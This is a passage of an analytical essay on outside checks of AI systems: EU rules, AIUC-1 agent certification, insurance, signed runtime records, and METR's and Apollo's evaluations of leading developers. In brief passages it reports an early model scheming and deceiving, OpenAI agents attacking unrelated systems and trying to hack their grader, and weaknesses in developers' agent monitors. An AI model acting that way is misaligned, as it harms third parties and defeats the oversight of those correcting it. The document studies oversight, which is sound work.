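The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and developers can comply with these rules by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter focuses on large-scale risks, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

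The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires a developer to include independent outside evaluators in testing its model. The developer can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already met the code's requirements, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer could claim the second exemption without searching very hard, but it has to justify the claim in a report to the AI Office.

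The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires developers to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, its written reasoning. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. But the developer selects the evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators influenced its decision to release the model, but it can report that they had no influence.

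### The European checks and the six questions

| Question | DSA audit | AI Act self-assessment | Notified body | Evaluators under the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical matters? | Yes, including rights and child safety | Yes, safety and rights | Yes, safety and rights | Partly, mostly large-scale dangers |
| Outside control? | Partly, since auditors often use the platform's definitions | No | Yes | Partly, since the developer sets the limits |
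| Safe from the company's money? | No | No | Usually no | No, the developer selects them |
| Acts during operation? | No, reviews the past year | No, before sale | Mostly before sale, with later checks | Partly, tests before and after release |
| Can block or compel? | No, but the Commission can | No | Yes, by refusing a certificate | No |
| Public findings? | Yes, with redactions | Mostly no | Mostly no | Often, if evaluators publish |

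The DSA audits count as an independent ethical layer in the loose sense. They are annual, public, and backed by a regulator with enforcement powers. They are also slow. The first round covered August 2023 to June 2024 and came out at the end of 2024, by which time the platforms had changed their software many times.

A notified body can keep a system off the market, which neither Axon's board nor New York's auditors could do. The EU gives notified bodies this power over only a small share of high-risk uses, and hiring is not among them. New York requires an outside auditor to test a hiring tool but lets the employer use it whatever the result. From December 2027, the EU will require new hiring tools to meet a standard of conduct but will let vendors assess their own compliance.

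## Certification and insurance for AI agents

A vendor that is legally allowed to assess its own hiring tool can still lose a sale if the customer wants an outside assessment. Several companies are trying to build a market for these assessments. One organisation writes a standard for the controls an AI agent should have, and an accredited firm checks an agent against it. An insurer then uses the result to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price, and customers begin to ask for the certificate before they buy. The scheme needs no law or public funding because the companies that want to sell agents pay for it.

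The clearest example is AIUC-1, a standard from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In an interview with Fortune (2025), Rune Kvist of AIUC cited two precedents. Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer after a series of house fires, and car insurers created crash-test standards. Kvist said that independent bodies, not Toyota, do the crash testing.

### What AIUC-1 requires

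AIUC updates the standard every quarter. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* sets out the January 2026 version, which has 49 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Stop leaks of personal data, keep customers' data separate |
| Security | 9 | Detect prompt injections, limit what the agent can do |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic replies, let people step in |
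| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts and unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a responsible person, keep logs, plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks and with weapons of mass destruction |

Five of the requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. These tests check for harmful replies, off-topic replies, invented facts, unsafe tool calls, and any other risks the company has listed.

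Most of this protects the company and its customers. Both requirements in the "Society" area concern criminal or catastrophic misuse, a narrower scope than the name suggests. Bias appears only as one kind of harmful output, alongside angry replies and offensive content. An agent that is polite to everyone but treats customers unequally when deciding their disputes could probably pass a test of its replies.

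AIUC has published an example close to the bank's in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The example is a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The company has to show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that each tool call is logged. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. A tester then tries to push the agent into unauthorised actions, and a report records the failures, the repairs and the remaining risk. The bank decides whether that risk is acceptable.

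The hotel's $240 would pass all these checks, because the agent used an approved tool to make a small, properly logged credit. The same AIUC document recommends that a bank's evidence include tests of fairness and of customers' ability to challenge decisions, "where relevant", but the January standard has no separate requirement for either. The bank could add unfairness to merchants to its own list of risks, which the quarterly tests would then have to cover, but it wouldn't be required to add it.

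### Who tests the agent

AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Schellman, a cybersecurity auditor and the first firm AIUC accredited, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). A company seeking certification first decides which agent to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the controls, helps to close them, and runs the technical tests. Schellman then audits the evidence, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman says this usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide on the website for Intercom's AI agent, says it takes four to ten weeks and that the certificate lasts 12 months if the quarterly tests continue.

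The quarterly tests are the best part of the design because an agent can change a lot between yearly audits. But the cybersecurity executive Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest as well. Zeltser also warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, which are the closest to ethics.

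The weak point is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps companies prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

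Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, which answers part of the criticism. But its chief executive, Desai (2026), writes in *Schellman CEO* that if a firm helped design the controls it evaluates, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny". AIUC would struggle to meet this standard, because its help with closing gaps comes close to designing controls. Desai was discussing evaluators of AI developers, however, and praises AIUC's work in the same article.

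AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to test strictly because they lose money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. This is a real improvement on rating agencies, which had no such stake, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describes insurance arranged through Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors take on risks. If those investors bear most of the losses, they have the strongest reason to want strict tests, while AIUC earns more from certifying more agents. Either way, the incentive applies only to harms that the policy covers.

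### Companies with certificates

Most of the companies that have announced certificates sell agents or automation software to other businesses. Intercom, whose agent answers customers' questions, was among the first. UiPath (2026), which makes automation software, announced its certificate in March after an audit by Schellman. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, followed in May, and its platform also supports AIUC-1 audits of other companies. BlackLine, which sells software to corporate finance departments, received its AIUC-1 certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026).

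UiPath, Fieldguide and BlackLine each announced that they were the first in their category to be certified, which suggests that certificates are still uncommon. But the number of auditors is growing. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November, and the British standards body BSI also offers the certification.

The bank would probably encounter AIUC-1 as a buyer of certified agents. If it bought a certified dispute agent, it would still write the agent's instructions, connect the agent to its own payment tools and set the agent's limits. AIUC says that a supplier's certificate doesn't show whether a bank has configured the agent properly.

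### Two older standards

Many corporate buyers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. To produce one, a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A SOC 2 examination can show that the bank restricts access to transaction records, but it doesn't test whether a customer can talk the bank's agent into an improper refund.

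In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly tests. This could spread AIUC-1 quickly, since buyers could ask for it alongside a report they already know. It also brings in accountants, who have long-standing rules on independence and can lose their licences for breaking them. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations describe the result as an independent review of "business risk". That description is accurate, but such a review mostly leaves out risks to the hotel.

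The AICPA has also proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments on the draft until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks whether the organisation has suitable policies, responsibilities and review procedures. The certificate doesn't cover how any particular agent behaves, so the bank could hold one while its dispute agent treated merchants badly. But the certifiers have more outside supervision than AIUC's auditors. ANAB, a US accreditation body, approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, according to Sensiba, whereas AIUC approves its own auditors.

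| | What it examines | Who oversees the examiner | What it could show about the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems | The accounting profession and licensing authorities | It protects customers' records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Outside accreditation bodies | It has AI policies and reviews them |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent | AIUC | Its agent resists attacks and stays within its limits |

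### Signed records in hospitals

All three are periodic examinations, so none can show a hospital whether a safety check was working when an AI tool advised a particular patient. The hospital usually has to rely on the vendor's own logs. GLACIS, a company that sells software for monitoring AI in health care, developed OVERT (Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust), an open standard for producing better evidence.

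The Digital Medicine Society's article *Building the infrastructure to close the gap* explains the process with the help of Jennifer Shannon, a physician and co-founder of GLACIS. GLACIS is a partner of the society, so the account comes from an interested party. The vendor or hospital first defines acceptable behaviour, for example by requiring a mental health chatbot to pass any sign of a crisis to a human clinician. GLACIS's software then checks every exchange against those rules, and can flag or stop a violation if the organisation's policy requires it. Finally, it produces a signed record of what happened.

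The signature is a code that the software computes from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the record. The signed record is an attestation, a signed statement that a control was active at a given time. If a patient sent the chatbot a worrying message at 2 a.m. and later came to harm, the hospital could confirm that the crisis filter examined the message and see the result. If the filter had been off that night, the vendor couldn't later produce a valid record that it was on, unless the vendor controlled the signing key.

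An OVERT record doesn't prove that the filter made the right decision. The hypothetical bank's filter missed 50 bad requests a day while working normally, and OVERT would produce a valid record of each miss. A signature also doesn't show that the rules were good, since the vendor or hospital wrote them. It covers only exchanges that passed through the monitoring software, so an investigator would need to check the records for gaps.

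Shannon, a doctor, describes an AI tool for writing up consultations that wrongly recorded a prescription of a mood stabiliser for a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder. Shannon noticed the error only after going back to the transcript. With signed records, an investigator could later establish what the tool had done, but to prevent the error, the hospital would have needed a rule that prescriptions in the note be checked against what the doctor had said.

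Hospitals can use their buying power to demand this evidence. Shannon describes one health system that refused to consider AI vendors unless they installed such software and submitted its records. Supporters of certification hope buyers will apply this kind of pressure, but this is only one customer. The patient data stays inside the organisation's own systems, which protects privacy but means that outsiders see the records only if the organisation or a court releases them.

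### How insurers have responded

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, introduced an insurance policy that covers its voice agents and the actions they take. According to AINews, AIUC-1 certification makes an agent eligible and requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Basing eligibility on certification is cruder than varying the premium with an agent's test results, but it gives companies a financial reason to pass. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC has raised $40 million from investors.

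Other insurers would prefer to avoid the risk, and some have asked for permission to add AI exclusions, clauses that remove AI-related losses from a policy. These requests are good evidence that some insurers are worried, but they don't show how many policies already exclude AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to grant or refuse the requests quickly. They also want governments to buy from leading AI developers only if those developers have explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's many co-authors work at AIUC, which would gain from that rule.

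Insurers also have little data on which to base prices. Bolivar (2026), in the trade news item *Insurance moves*, reports that one in five policyholders has already filed an AI-related claim. Claims are common if that figure is representative, but a count of people who have ever claimed doesn't show how often losses happen in a year or how much they cost, and an insurer needs both to set a premium. AIUC's pitch, as Neely reports it, is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, which is a possible loss rather than a recorded one.

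Shared models make the problem harder because many agents can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million a year, and its annual payout exceeds $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the agents run on the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the second pattern. This probably explains part of the interest in exclusions. AIUC also warns that its own industry could create "correlated false confidence" by relying on a few certifiers or testing methods.

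### What a premium leaves out

Neely argues that insurance disciplines companies faster than any governance framework because "the premium becomes the audit". On this view, nobody can deploy an agent that nobody will insure. That is doubtful, because companies, unlike drivers, generally aren't required by law to insure their AI agents, and a large bank can afford to pay for many failures itself.

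Where a company does buy insurance, the premium reflects the losses that people can claim. As an invented example, suppose the dispute agent has a 2% chance each year of leaking data, which would lead to $5 million in claims, and a 10% chance of falling for a fraud that costs $500,000. The expected claims from these risks are $100,000 and $50,000 a year. The agent also wrongly takes $240 from each of 10,000 merchants, or $2.4 million in total, but merchants recover only 1% of that through claims, which adds $24,000. Expected claims total $174,000, and if the insurer adds 40% for its costs and profit, the premium is about $244,000.

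A better data filter that costs $30,000 and halves the risk of a leak would cut the bank's premium by $70,000, so the bank would buy it. Hearing from merchants before crediting customers would cost $100,000 and prevent 90% of the wrongful credits. It would save merchants about $2.2 million but cut the premium by only about $30,000, so the bank has no financial reason to do it. Even that premium saving would disappear if the policy made the bank pay the first few thousand dollars of each claim.

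Insurance can protect people who aren't the insurer's customers, provided they are able to claim. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the driver's policy pays for the injury, and the insurer charges dangerous drivers more. But the victims of many ethical harms don't know about them, can't prove them, or have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Insurance is therefore likely to make agents more secure and reliable, and could reduce some large harms to the public, but it gives companies little reason to fix unfairness that affects many people slightly.

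### Certificates, signed records and the six questions

AIUC-1 partly meets the subject-matter criterion, because it covers some harmful and biased outputs. It also partly meets the control criterion. AIUC writes the rules and runs the tests, but the company seeking the certificate chooses the agent, the auditor and some of the risks. AIUC-1 therefore counts as an independent ethical layer in the loose sense.

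The certification is not financially independent, since the company pays for its own examination and can let the certificate lapse. The insurance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The quarterly tests are more frequent than any audit in New York or under the EU's platform rules, but they only sample the agent's behaviour and can't stop a particular credit. AIUC can withhold a certificate and an insurer can refuse cover, but the company may still sell the agent without either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) lets anyone confirm that UiPath holds a certificate, but it doesn't show what the testers found.

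OVERT does better on timing because its checks run during each exchange and can stop a violation. It covers ethics only if the vendor or hospital writes rules that do. The organisation also decides what happens when the software finds a violation, and it doesn't have to publish the records.

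## Outside evaluators at the leading AI developers

AIUC's testers examine one agent at a time, but most agents run on models from a handful of developers. A fault in one of those models can affect thousands of products. A small group of outside evaluators tests the models and, increasingly, checks how the developers work. They look mainly for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. During 2026 some developers, above all Anthropic, let evaluators see much more than before, but they still need a developer's invitation.

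### Who the evaluators are and what they do

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI agents can do without human help. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. Its US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and does the same.

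A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it may face political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said CAISSI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, although the center is an independent division of its department.

Evaluators do much of their work shortly before a model's release. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had tested could complete, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions and, in an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which results mattered. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks weren't hard enough to find the limit of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on past trends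 and a little extra information from Anthropic.

An evaluator can advise against a release. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived unusually often, and recommended that Anthropic not deploy that version. Anthropic published the advice, changed the model and released a later version. The advice was useful, but Anthropic alone decided when the problem was small enough to release the model.

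Evaluators also review risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models and safeguards are safe enough. They check whether the evidence supports the argument. This can reveal flaws that testing the model would miss, such as a badly designed staff survey.

Some evaluators investigate incidents. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the software grading their work. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Its president, Chris Painter, then gave written testimony to the US Senate, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications. METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

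### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model requests and see what comes back, but can't see its internals, the company's logs or any documents. This is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but provides much weaker evidence that it won't, especially if the behaviour is rare or the model acts differently when it detects a test.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will happen about ten times a day. The developer's logs would contain those cases, and an evaluator with access could search for them.

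| Access | What the evaluator can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and actions | Most of the test of Mythos 5 |
| Reasoning | The steps the model writes out before it answers | Ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Documents and data | Private reports, internal test results, answers to questions | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Staff and daily work | Models in training, decisions, conversations with employees | Evaluators working inside Anthropic |

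The test of Mythos 5.1, published in September, combined several of these. METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and access to the model with its reasoning visible, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. But METR's own tests only supplemented the information from Anthropic, and METR would have had little chance of finding a mistake in the benchmark scores in ten working days. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

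Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can explain which documents matter and what the documents leave out. He says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

Wider access also creates a security risk for the developer. According to METR, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several rivals' secrets is an attractive target. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to be careful, though they also have a less legitimate interest in keeping embarrassing material private.

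### From the end of 2025 to the end of 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, found that as of December 2025 leading AI developers faced less rigorous outside scrutiny than makers of consumer products, companies that publish financial statements, or food suppliers. Evaluators typically got limited access, which placed their work at about the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance. Brundage leads an institute that promotes AI audits and so has a reason to stress the gap, but METR's own account of the Mythos 5 test describes similar limits.

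Access grew the following year. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a developer could escape its control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, and all four gave METR access to internal models and their unedited reasoning. Access to internal models matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a test just before release would come too late to catch problems in that period.

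METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more often, publishing one pilot review by the end of 2025 and four more reviews between March and November 2026. These reviews show in some detail how useful extra access is.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The March review covered Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) received the report unredacted. METR's next review, in May, was more critical.

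In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development, meaning research done by AI with little human help. The evidence included a survey of how employees used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few participants, that its questions were too broad and that their framing could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

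The size of the survey mattered because Anthropic was arguing that something wasn't happening. In a hypothetical survey, if none of 15 randomly chosen employees thought the model could do a researcher's job, up to about 18% of all employees could still think so, at 95% confidence. If none of 150 thought so, the limit would fall to about 2%.

METR also objected, more fundamentally, that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

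METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the private material behind this judgement. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It then published two versions of its review, one on the report as first received and one that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR advised people to read the original. This was a good decision, because a review of only the corrected report would have hidden the mistakes.

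Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined its account of misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing aims that their makers didn't intend. They worked only from the report's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, the public might never have known it existed.

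For a review published in November, Anthropic gave METR the private version of the August report and a large amount of other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its speed. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would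 have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

The public statement wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it made the company sound more certain than it was. This mattered because a small difference could mean that a warning threshold had been crossed. No outsider could have discovered the problem from the public report, so exposing it required an evaluator who could read both versions and publish the difference.

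According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster.

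This reason is believable, since a rival would learn a lot from details of how Anthropic speeds up its research. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can check. The public has to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

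### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei was calling for AI development to slow down, and wanted the evaluators to verify that companies were doing so. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the access would be permanent.

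Chiodo called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". One objection is that evaluators who have a desk and a badge, and who join the staff for drinks on Fridays, come to see employees as friends and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

This serious problem is hard to avoid, because Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all. Evaluators who never meet the staff will miss things, but daily contact may lead them to go easy on the people they evaluate. Replacing the evaluators every year or two would help, but it would remove people who had learned how the company works. Amodei's comparison with banks is also imperfect, because a bank supervisor who finds a serious problem is backed by a regulator with legal powers, while METR has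 only its agreement with Anthropic and its public reputation.

The other objection concerns redaction. Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo said that a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei said, however, that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards remained doubtful and expected politics and commerce to drive redaction decisions.

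Amodei's rule is worth having, and a total ban on redactions would be unwise, since a report on a model's dangers could contain instructions for causing harm. But the same information can be both unfavourable and proprietary. For example, evidence that AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research would alarm the public and interest competitors. Anthropic could redact it for the permitted reason, perhaps sincerely, and still hide the bad news. The best protection is METR's right, which it used in November, to disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

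Anthropic has since carried out part of the plan. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed earlier to do it, so the old veto still applied.

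Six people can't examine everything at a company the size of Anthropic. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for each role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

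Anthropic's October announcement states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR tested Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

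Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Accenture could survive losing this client, but the loss might do much more harm to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so it has some interest in those companies believing that AI is safe.

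### The White House accord

Soon after Amodei's essay, the US government asked other developers to accept outside checks too. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Later government statements list SpaceX instead of xAI.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results.

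President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord has no legal force, though it mentions possible future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted, citing Semafor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

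| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check compliance |

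The five promises set a deadline for hiring the auditors but not for finishing the audits, and none requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The last promise is the weakest because it only requires a company to aim to hold a meeting, so a company that tries and fails has arguably kept it.

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments and would probably welcome stricter rules for its competitors, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could have met the December deadline either by giving a team of specialists access to its staff and data for a year or by paying a consultancy to spend two weeks confirming that certain documents exist.

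It is unclear whether METR, the best-known evaluator, counts as an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement, said that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. An audit measures a company against stated criteria, and the accord contains hardly any. METR's recent reviews are closer to audits because they compare Anthropic's evidence with the company's own claims and thresholds. Anthropic has probably already met the December deadline through METR and Accenture, and its October announcement mentions the accord as one reason for their work.

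The independent directors on the board committee don't work for the company's managers, and they can demand documents and question executives. They may also be able to delay a product, which no evaluator can do. But they owe their legal duties to the company, so they aren't a third party. Those duties could conflict with the public's interests if a risky release would be very profitable and most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

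### Illinois and the other states

A developer that misses the accord's December deadline risks only embarrassment, but an Illinois law, SB 315, makes outside audits compulsory. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

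California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but a developer can comply by stating that none did. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, give them 72 hours to report a serious incident, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

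Yearly audits are a good way to check a company's procedures, such as who can delay a release and whether staff follow the safety framework, but they are too slow to check each model. METR published evaluations of three new Anthropic models between June 9 and September 22, 2026, so an audit of one year's practices could arrive several models late. Illinois could also have the same problems as New York City's hiring law if companies can choose a lenient auditor or ignore a bad result.

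### Evaluators and the six questions

Outside evaluators mostly judge harm on a very large scale. They wouldn't normally check whether an agent treats merchants fairly, and an evaluator at the company that trained the bank's model couldn't see the bank's disputes. Their work counts as an independent ethical layer in the loose sense, because they are third parties and usually choose their own methods, but the developer still controls what they can see.

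METR's unpaid work comes closer to financial independence than any purchased audit or certificate, but Accenture's contract follows the usual model, in which the audited company pays. Neither evaluator has guaranteed access. Anthropic could end its voluntary commitment, though doing so would now attract a lot of attention.

The timing of outside evaluation has improved the most. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, while it is still fairly easy to change, and can follow how the company uses it afterwards. But no known arrangement lets METR, Apollo or a government institute check a customer's request or an agent's payment in a public product as it happens.

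Evaluators can't stop a release either. A bad evaluation doesn't automatically block one, though a government may sometimes be able to do so with other legal powers, such as export controls. Apollo could only advise against the early version of Claude Opus 4, and METR could only criticise the February risk report. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the delay as voluntary.

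Evaluators publish more than most certifiers or filter vendors do. METR states in its reports what access it had and who could edit the text, so readers can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. The six companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31, but the accord does not require those auditors to disclose the same information.

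## How rare these layers are, and why

The auditors that the six companies hire this month will be able to do only what their contracts allow. Most outside checks on AI are limited in a similar way. The table lists the strongest examples of each kind of arrangement, and none of them passes on all six questions.

| Arrangement | Ethical matters? | Outside control? | Safe from the company's money? | Acts during operation? | Can block or compel? | Public findings? |
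|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter run by a vendor | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| New York bias audit | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU platform audit | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU notified body | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Partly | Yes | Mostly no |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
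| METR at Anthropic | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly yes |

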